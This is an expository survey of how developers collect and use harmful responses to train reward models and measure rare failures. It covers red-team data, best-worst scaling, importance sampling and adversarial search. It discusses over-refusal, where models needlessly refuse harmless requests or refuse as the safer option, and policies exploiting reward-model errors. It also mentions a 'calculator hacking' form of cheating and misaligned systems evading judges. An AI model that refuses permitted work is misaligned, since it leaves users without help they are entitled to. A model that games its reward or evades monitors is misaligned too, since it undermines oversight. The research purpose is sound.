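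Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-team prompt, and the policy only has to recognize that the request is harmful. Recognizing harmful requests seems to be easy. In a separate experiment, they built a detector from a model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts alone. Given one harmful and one ordinary prompt, the detector rated the harmful one as stranger about 85% of the time. Showing the detector ten harmful prompts raised that to 94%.

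Comparing only responses from the bad end of the range can go wrong. In the warfarin example, if the comparisons contain only the refusal B and the dangerous answers C and D, B is the best response in the data. The data gives the reward model no evidence that A, the useful warning, is better, so a policy that always refuses looks ideal.

Some evidence from training also favors data that covers both good and bad responses. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) compares language models trained on accepted responses, rejected responses, and both. Training on both was faster than training on either alone.

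Bai and colleagues advise having red-team workers choose the better response, but this proved difficult when they tried it in early versions. Some workers found it confusing to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harm, and they often made errors as a result. The team concluded that the task needed clearer instructions. Meanwhile, they partly fixed the exaggerated replies by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This changes the prompts the policy trains on but adds no examples of a skilled answer to a harmful request.

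### The cost in needless refusals

*BeaverTails* reports the same problem with Anthropic's data. A policy trained on it often declined to answer or left out important detail. The paper attributes this to the data's format, because many turns in the long conversations have little to do with either helpfulness or harm.

Even a policy that rarely refuses harmless requests can make more needless refusals than justified ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a policy refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it makes 990 justified refusals and 19,980 needless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. Developers can't measure this problem with a red-team dataset, because nearly every conversation in it is an attempt to provoke harm. They need harmless requests that look alarming, like the one about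 killing a Linux process.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that how the scores are distributed also contributes. Safety classifiers tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a policy trained on them gets little credit for a careful partial answer and may refuse as the safer option. Policies trained with the group's severity-sensitive reward model balanced helpfulness and safety better than existing methods did. OpenAI adopted graded penalties for GPT-5 because of a similar complaint about training models to refuse.

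Bai and colleagues could adjust the trade-off by changing how much they emphasized each goal, training either models that avoided almost every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. They did not report how the rate of needless refusals changes with the amount of red-team data, which a developer would need to know to decide how much to collect.

### Asking for the best and the worst

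Researchers can collect data on both good and bad responses by simply asking annotators to pick the best and the worst in each list. Researchers who study consumer choice call this best-worst scaling. The marketing scholar Jordan Louviere introduced it in 1991, building on mathematical psychology from the 1960s. Annotators usually see four items at a time, and their two choices determine the order of every pair except the middle two, or five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is the share of times annotators picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

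Answers to the second question provide a lot of information about bad responses. The table gives the Fisher information about a bad response's score under the Plackett-Luce model, assuming that bad responses score 4 units below good ones and the other scores are known.

| The four responses | Best only | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Three good, one bad | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Two good, two equally bad | 0.009 | 0.25 |

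When a list contains one bad response, having annotators name the worst response as well as the best gives about five times as much information about the bad one as naming only the best, and practically as much as a full ranking. With two bad responses, the gain is nearly thirtyfold, because the annotator has to decide which of the two is worse.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and phrases. For one set of annotations, people rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). For the other, which had the same total number of annotations, they picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. The researchers then split each set in half at random and checked how closely the halves agreed.

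The rank correlation between halves was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. Its advantage was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time. A long answer about medicines is surely harder to judge than a two-word phrase, so best-worst scaling may help there too, though this experiment can't confirm it.

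*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to harm by having 725 crowdworkers pick the most and least offensive of four Reddit comments at a time. They made 95,255 annotations of 6,000 comments, with about 48 judgements per comment, and scores from two halves of the annotations had a correlation of 0.88. The researchers argue that comparisons also help with desensitization, because a worker who has read several vile comments may no longer consider a moderately offensive one offensive but can still tell which of two is worse.

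Hada and colleagues point out that searching for swear words and slurs finds open abuse but misses veiled insults. To collect enough offensive comments, they instead favored comments with strongly negative or agitated words and chose a third of the sample at random. A developer searching for bad responses faces the same problem, because response D contains no alarming words.

People may even agree more about the worst item than about the best. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of annotators judged old wildlife reports. Their agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) was 0.62 and 0.65 for the worst item, and 0.56 and 0.51 for the best. The paper suggests this is probably a quirk of its data, and judging wildlife reports is very different from judging dangerous advice.

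Like any comparison, though, best-worst choices can't show where acceptable responses begin.

*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) describes training a reward model on choices of this kind, but to judge how funny memes are. The closest evidence for safety comes from *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), which studies datasets built by drawing N responses and pairing the best one with another. The experiments used general prompts, with a reward model as the judge. When there were few pairs, pairing the best response with the worst produced more accurate reward models than pairing it with a random one. With many pairs, the two methods did about equally well.

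They also derive what a reward model learns from such data. In the simplest case, the rejected response is an independent random draw. If every individual response is rare, their result reduces to

$$r_A - r_B = (N-1)\,\log\frac{u_A}{u_B}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the quantiles of the two responses, the shares of draws that are no better than each. Say N is 4, a harmful response has a quantile of 0.1 and an acceptable one has a quantile of 0.2. The learned gap is 2.1. If the developer replaces some of the better responses with mediocre ones that rank between the two, the acceptable response might move up to 0.4, and the gap doubles to 4.2. The harm is the same in both cases. What changed is how many responses lie between the two.

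Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend including many flawed but harmless responses in safety data. They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF by making responses in one band of reward scores more or less common before forming the pairs. Adding low-scoring responses most clearly improved the reward model's accuracy. Adding high-scoring responses or removing low-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

This is the closest to a direct test of whether having too few bad responses causes errors, and the result supports the idea. But the researchers varied the share of low-scoring responses rather than dangerous ones, in a dataset that was already mostly unsafe. They also report overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the reward model got better at ranking two harmful responses.

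### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Workers who must weigh helpfulness and harm in a single choice can prefer different responses from the same pair. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organized. The second is more helpful and the first is safer, so the choice depends on which quality the worker puts first.

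*BeaverTails* was the first large dataset to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. The researchers took prompts from Anthropic's red-team conversations and another collection, and had Alpaca-7B write the responses. A team of more than 70 workers checked the responses against 14 categories of harm, such as self-harm, drugs and privacy violations, and labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for each quality. The dataset contains 333,963 safety labels, 55% of them "unsafe", and 361,903 comparisons for each quality.

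As in *Safe RLHF*, the safety label sets the cost model's zero point. It works like a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

To measure the benefit, the *BeaverTails* team trained Alpaca-7B in five ways and had GPT-4 compare each result with the original model.

| Data used in training | More helpful than the original | More harmless than the original |
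|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings plus safety labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Helpfulness rankings, highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness rankings, average of 14 harm classifiers | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One ranking that combines both qualities | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's data | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Separate rankings did much better than one combined ranking, but the researchers also used a different training algorithm for each, so the 14-point gain in harmlessness doesn't come from the labels alone. Ranking responses by harm added about 18 points over the better of the two classifier methods, and this comparison is cleaner because the algorithm is the same. The researchers note that a response in several categories of harm isn't necessarily worse than a response in only one.

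The cost model trained on these data was still much better at detecting harm than at judging its severity. It matched the workers' safety label for 95.6% of responses but predicted which of two responses they considered more harmful only 74.4% of the time.

As a policy improves, it produces fewer harmful responses for people to label. During the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the policy learned to handle most of the original safety prompts, so from the second round on, researchers had to attack it themselves to find prompts that still drew harmful responses.

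### Grades of severity and lists of rules

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) labels each harmful response as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-lived, and the victim recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and may seriously injure an individual, so professionals or the government need to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and requires national or international resources. The dataset contains 265,000 responses to 44,600 prompts, with 19 categories of harm and 166,800 preference judgements. Language models wrote most of the prompts and were instructed to produce minor, moderate and severe versions.

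These grades are coarse. Response D, which could put one person in hospital, would probably count as moderate, along with much milder and much worse advice. The grades are also hard to predict. A classifier trained on the labels separated safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy, but correctly graded only 47% of minor, 85% of moderate and 64% of severe cases.

Ji and colleagues made the same comparison as *BeaverTails*, between separate rankings and a single one, on three versions of Alpaca. With separate rankings, the share of comparisons in which the trained model was more harmless than the original rose from 86.1% to 86.5% for the first version, from 88.6% to 94.0% for the second and from 86.8% to 92.5% for the third. Helpfulness improved by 3 to 6 points. The training methods again differed along with the labels, but here the gain in safety was at most 6 points. The severity labels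 did not contribute to this gain, because the cost model used only the rankings and the safe or unsafe labels.

The same experiment suggests that it matters which model wrote the bad responses that people label. The first version of Alpaca wrote the *BeaverTails* responses, and training that version on them gave a harmlessness win rate of 83.7%. The rate was only 63.8% for the second version and 77.1% for the third. All three versions wrote responses for PKU-SafeRLHF, and each had a win rate of at least 86% when trained on that dataset. But PKU-SafeRLHF, the newer dataset, also has about a third less garbled text, so which model wrote the responses may explain only part of the difference.

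Ji and colleagues also checked a cost model against people's absolute judgements of how safe responses were. The model's scores tracked the annotators' grades fairly closely, and a cost of zero fell near the line the annotators drew between safe and unsafe. This is encouraging for ordinary harmful responses, but checking the model on rare catastrophes would require a much larger test.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke harm down into specific rules. They trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chat model, to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each worker saw one rule, tried to make the model break it, and then reported whether they had succeeded. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several responses. No one had to provoke harm and choose the least harmful response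 at the same time, the combination that had confused some of Anthropic's workers.

One reward model learned from the rule reports to predict violations, and others learned from the choices of the best response. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where workers tried to make it do so. It broke the rules less often than the earlier versions did, and raters preferred its answers more often, so combining the reward models seems to avoid the worst of the trade-off in Anthropic's early models.

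Glaese and colleagues rarely saw the original model produce harmful language unless someone provoked it, so they drew most of their rules on harm from published research. These rules direct workers toward harms that sampling would miss, but they cover only harms that someone has already thought of, and the researchers stress that the list is incomplete. A yes-or-no report also can't show how bad a violation is, so C and D would count the same under a rule against medical advice.

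Some harms don't show up in any single conversation. The researchers found that training made Sparrow better at following its rules but could also make the model more biased across many responses.

### Disagreement about harm

People agree fairly well on whether a response is harmful, but much less on which of two responses is worse. In *BeaverTails*, workers agreed on 81.7% of safety labels and only 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement on helpfulness was similar, at 62.4%.

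Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each worker finds it independently with the same probability $q$. Two workers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 60.9% on harmlessness comparisons implies that a worker is right about 73% of the time, compared with about 90% for the safety label. A developer would need a majority vote of seven workers to make a harmlessness comparison as reliable as one worker's safety label. But much of the disagreement probably comes from pairs that are about equally bad, and misordering those does little damage. Extra votes are most valuable for pairs where one response might be far worse than the other.

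Best-worst scaling makes some use of disagreement between workers. If they are split over which of two comments is more offensive, the comments get similar scores, as they should.

Judges also disagree more when responses are worse. *BeaverTails* compared how people, GPT-4 and its own classifier judged four models' answers to 140 red-team prompts. The judges disagreed more about the two less safe models, mainly over which answers were unsafe. A developer who collects more bad responses should therefore expect noisier labels. Ni and Lai's analysis suggests that wrong labels are especially harmful when training focuses on the worst outcomes.

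A few workers' views can strongly influence a dataset. In Anthropic's project, about 20 of the early crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers selected them for the quality of their writing instead of checking their labels. When Bai and colleagues later compared their own judgements with the workers' on about 320 pairs, covering both helpfulness and harm, the two groups agreed only 63% of the time.

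### The strain of the work

The people who label these responses have to read many unpleasant ones. Anthropic warned its workers that they might encounter upsetting content and often invited them to switch to helpfulness conversations. DeepMind limited how much data it collected on sensitive topics, surveyed workers about their well-being and let them skip any task or rule without penalty. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 28 full-time annotators worked eight-hour weekdays for an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice the minimum wage in Beijing.

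These protections may also affect the data. If many workers skip the most distressing subjects, the dataset will have the fewest labels for some of the worst harms. Workers who don't skip them may become desensitized and start to label serious harm as mild. Developers can hire more people and rotate them between tasks, which raises the cost of each label. They can also have language models produce and judge some of the bad responses.

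## Can automated search supply the missing bad responses?

Automated search can find harmful responses that would take millions of draws to find by ordinary sampling. It is less certain to find the ones most useful for training a reward model, because it can only collect responses that some judge recognizes as bad.

Safety-trained models still give harmful responses, though rarely. Angell and colleagues put 313 openly harmful requests to five such models, without any tricks to defeat their training. For each request, they first took one greedy response, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random responses.

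| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling raised the number of requests that Olmo-3-7B answered harmfully from one to 56. It also changed the order of the models. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but it answered more with over 1,000 samples per request.

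These figures required more than three million responses per model, all to requests where harm is relatively likely. Dangerous answers to an innocent question, such as the one about warfarin, may be much rarer.

### Estimating a rare harm from a few hundred responses

Importance sampling lowers the cost. Instead of sampling the model under test, one samples a different model that gives harmful responses more often, called the proposal, and then corrects for the difference:

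$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the tested model assigns to response $y_i$, $q$ is the probability the proposal assigns to it, and $h$ is 1 if a judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy gives response D, the maximum dose for a week, once in 10,000 draws, and the proposal gives it once in five. Each D from the proposal is then weighted by 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 draws from the proposal, D appears about 100 times, and 100 × 0.0005 / 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that rate. Drawing 500 responses from the policy itself would produce no D 95% of the time, and matching the 9% error would take about 1.25 million draws.

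The reduction in samples is smaller in practice because harmful responses take many forms with different weights. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

A bigger problem arises when the proposal rarely produces one kind of harmful answer. Suppose a fifth of the policy's harmful answers recommend the maximum dose, while the rest tell the user to stop taking warfarin for a few days. The proposal produces the first kind once in five draws but the second only once in 100,000. About 99.5% of runs of 500 draws then contain no answer of the second kind and give an estimated rate near 0.00002, a fifth of the true figure. The other runs overestimate the rate by a factor of about 160. Although the estimate is correct on average, a few repeated runs would probably all give similar low figures,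 which would make the wrong answer look reliable.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the usual check, how evenly the weights are spread, can give a good result even when whole kinds of failure are missing. They also note that Angell and colleagues had reference values only down to 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the brute-force sample contained no harmful response, so their comparison skips the rarest harms. For one request, they report a rate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

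Yang and colleagues mostly tested their method on events that a program can verify, such as whether a particular word appears in a text, so that they could compare its estimates with known answers. The method handled events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, it needed on average more than 800 times less computation than plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. A search for a particular word can measure how close a model is to writing it, but nobody has a comparable measure for harm in general.

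Rewording a request can change the estimated rate of harmful answers far more than sampling error does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to provoke harm. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users phrase it differently.

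### Forecasting the worst request from a small test set

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest requests in a small test set to forecast the highest risk in a much larger one. They find that $-\log(-\log p)$ rises roughly linearly with $\log n$, where $p$ is the risk that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They fit a line to the ten riskiest requests and extend it to larger $n$.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the risk by the same factor. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have a risk of at least 1 in $10^6$ and the riskiest 0.1% a risk of at least 1 in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have a risk of about 1 in 60, although no request in the test set had a risk close to that.

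Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts with 100 to 1,000 test requests and 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst risk 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed risks was too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed dangerous phrase or keyword, which is easy to calculate but only a proxy for harmful help. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten data points and assume that later requests come from the same source as the test set.

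Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with their own estimates of harm. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. The random split probably put versions of the same request in both parts, which would make this easier than predicting risks on new subjects.

Importance sampling requires access to the tested model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the responses. It scores a batch of responses for severity, keeps the prompts that produced the worst ones, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach responses with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the original mix of prompts. The method therefore shows how common severe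 failures are, whereas ordinary red-teaming only finds them. It worked with as few as 200 responses.

So far they have tried it only on overlong and repetitive output, where a program can calculate the severity. They also warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial mix of prompts, not to what users type. Applying the method to harm would require a scorer that can tell a mild violation from a serious one at every stage, and the safety classifiers that Jiang and colleagues tested did this poorly.

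Importance sampling gives a developer new responses to train on, which forecasts do not. In the first warfarin example, 500 draws from the proposal yielded about 100 harmful responses. Getting that many from the policy would have taken about a million draws. Angell and colleagues use such responses only for measurement.

### Training the policy on what a second model finds

Reinforcement learning has little effect on bad responses once the policy rarely produces them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model alongside the policy to produce the responses that the policy should stop giving. Ideally, the second model's responses follow this distribution:

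$$\text{target}(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,e^{-\lambda r(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of giving response $y$, $r(y)$ is the response's score, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly low scores count. The factor $\pi(y)$ keeps the search on bad responses that the policy might still give. Suppose the policy answers the warfarin question with A 70% of the time, B almost 30% of the time and D once in 10,000 times. If $\lambda$ is 5 and the scores come from reward model 1, D makes up more than 99.9% of the target distribution.

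Each training step raises the policy's average reward as usual and also lowers the log-probability of responses from the target. The second model only approximates the target, so Zhao and colleagues correct for the mismatch with importance weights.

The first test of the new method used a toy problem with one prompt and two-token answers, which made it possible to calculate the exact probability that the policy would swear. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward.

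The larger experiments used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if it scored below a fixed, very low threshold. They compared their method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, with training that penalizes low scores more heavily, and with a version that searches only the policy's own samples. Their method achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad responses, although with the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad responses were rarest. The policy received half as many updates under their method, because the second model used half of the samples.

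Zhao and colleagues used CVaR as a measure, averaging the worst 0.01% of responses from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one. By that measure too, the new method had the better trade-off. They did not test it against CVaR training, but they describe the risk-averse fine-tuning of Chaudhary and colleagues as similar to the version without a second model.

The method helped when the policy was close to the end of its training, but with a weaker KL penalty, which makes training take longer, it fell far behind competitors that had made twice as many updates. A policy that rarely misbehaves at the outset may also give the second model too little to learn from. Some of the safer behavior was evasive. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the small trained model called it a fascinating question and began to explain that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

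An earlier version of the method compared the second model's responses with each other and raised the probability of those that scored above their average. The policy soon learned to give bad responses that were not quite the worst. Training a policy directly on comparisons between bad responses is risky, so Kumar and colleagues left such comparisons out of their DPO data.

### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

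The second model helps the policy avoid responses that the reward model already scores low, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for those errors. They start with one policy that reliably writes good responses and another that reliably writes bad ones. As each policy writes, the reward model scores the policy's five most likely next tokens, and the researchers use these scores to steer the text, producing good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

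They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already separated most confidently, because earlier work had found such pairs to be especially influential. If a new response reversed the order of its pair, they kept it and added the corrected pair to the training set. They then trained a new reward model from scratch. The training sets grew by about 10%.

Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, or three and nine fewer correct pairs out of 512. To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang padded the test responses, repeated or misspelled harmful words in them, or capitalized those words. On average, these changes reduced the new reward models' accuracy less than the old ones', with a slight exception for capitals. An automated judge also rated policies trained on the new models' scores as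 slightly less harmful.

However, their formula for robustness alters only the preferred response in each pair, so it measures whether a good response keeps its high score when garbled, not whether a bad response can get a high score. The search was also weaker at finding overrated bad responses, and did no better at this than simpler methods that don't use the reward model. Considering ten or more tokens at each step found more of these responses but made the text less readable.

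Overrated bad responses are the main target of Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy that writes responses which one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. Its reward is

$$r_1(y) - \lambda\,r_2(y)$$

with $\lambda$ usually above 1, as long as $r_1(y)$ exceeds the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt. Below that average, the policy gets a penalty instead. Big disagreements between reward models turn out to be informative. In a test where a larger reward model stood in for true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong one among the responses this search produced (−0.70).

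The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response and labeled as the rejected one, and trained a new reward model. After two such rounds, the search no longer found anything. Reinforcement learning on the resulting reward models could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit their errors. This is the best evidence that artificial bad responses can improve a reward model, because the experiment measured the effect on later training and not just on a test set.

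### A judge with the same blind spot

Each of these searches relies on a scorer to determine which responses are bad. Suppose Zhao and colleagues' method used reward model 2, which scores D almost as high as the harmless refusal. With the same policy and the same $\lambda$, D would make up about 0.05% of the target distribution and the refusal about 96%. The extra training would mostly make the refusal less likely. The method's reported success wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the evaluation uses the same reward model to classify responses as bad.

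A second scorer helps only if its scores differ from those of the reward model under attack. If Bukharin and colleagues' search attacked reward model 2 and used reward model 1 as the second scorer, the two would disagree sharply about D. If both had learned from annotators who like long, confident answers, they would agree, and the search would not favor D. In the synthetic experiments, the two reward models were trained on the same data in a different order, so the same bad responses were missing from both models' training. For the leading reward models, Bukharin and colleagues used a separately developed second scorer and had people and large language models check the results.

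The search might miss D even with a perfect second opinion, because it keeps only responses that score above average. If the policy gives A and B equally often, reward model 2 overrates D but still scores it below average, so the search would pass over it. The error could still matter to a developer who wants dangerous answers to score far below refusals.

Judges also flag some harmless responses, which distorts measurement more than training data. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the policy's responses is harmful and a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the policy's responses, which is about 11 times in 10,000, so the estimated rate of harm is 11 times too high. But if a fifth of the proposal's responses are harmful, only about 0.4% of the flagged ones are harmless, so a developer could use the flagged responses as rejected responses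 without much risk. Harmful responses that the judge misses are left out of both the estimate and the training data.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades them. If people labeled a sample of the responses that the judges passed, they would find some of these misses, but probably not the rarest.

### Telling artificial failures apart by style

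Many of the responses these searches find look odd. Bukharin and colleagues report overrated responses with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle. Pathmanathan and Huang's examples are full of misspellings and stray capitals. In one, a user asks how to steal personal data. The reward model gave the preferred response 3.4, the rejected one 2.8 and a misspelled variant 6.0. All three responses help the user do this, so the corrected pair teaches the reward model that the misspelled answer is worse, but not that helping is wrong.

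If artificial bad responses share a surface flaw, such as misspellings, the reward model can learn to score text with that flaw far below the rest. It then has little left to learn from those pairs, even if it still can't judge the advice. Response D is neatly organised and correctly spelled, so it would keep its score.

The proportion of artificial pairs matters too. When Pathmanathan and Huang updated an existing reward model on the artificial pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary BeaverTails pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a constraint meant to keep the model close to its earlier state raised accuracy only to 52.3%. Retraining on all the data together avoided the drop.

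One remedy is to pair good and bad responses that differ only in what matters. The matched advice pairs of Puri and Prakash, with the sound advice marked as chosen, would keep a reward model from relying on style alone. But they trained on such pairs only with the labels reversed, so their results don't show how much correct labels would help. A developer could also train a simple classifier to distinguish artificial failures from equally harmful ones produced by the policy. If the classifier succeeds easily, the artificial failures probably have a recognizable style.

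According to *Two to Tango* (2026), a paper on safe fine-tuning, harmful examples can train a model that detects or scores unsafe text, serve as responses for the policy to move away from, and test a finished model. The paper advises keeping these uses separate where necessary, so that test examples don't leak into training. For reward models, the training pairs and the test should also come from different search methods. If both come from the same method, a reward model can pass the test by recognizing patterns specific to that method.

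### Do the found failures resemble those in use?

A search favors failures that are easy for it to find, which may not be the ones users encounter. OpenAI has tested a related question about prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response, and had a new model write a replacement. They compared the rate of misbehavior in these replacements with the rate after release. The alternative to using real conversations was a set of prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models misbehaved on them.

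For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The hand-picked prompts, which also came from real users, predicted it only 54% of the time, close to chance. Prompts that reliably provoke failures are evidently a poor guide to which failures are becoming more common. They could still make good training data, since a reward model can learn from a failure whether or not it is common. But a developer who uses them to decide which bad responses to collect may concentrate on the wrong ones.

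Replaying conversations can also underestimate how often bad responses occur, or miss them entirely. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most such errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model. They also set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 3 in 100,000, so a harm that occurs once in a million responses would probably go unnoticed.

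The two approaches could be combined by taking prompts from real conversations and using importance sampling to find the rare bad responses to them. Angell and colleagues suggest a similar combination as future work, with prompts from a model of ordinary users instead of real conversations. In their experiments, they needed prompts on which harm was common enough to check, and harm is rarer than that on most ordinary prompts.
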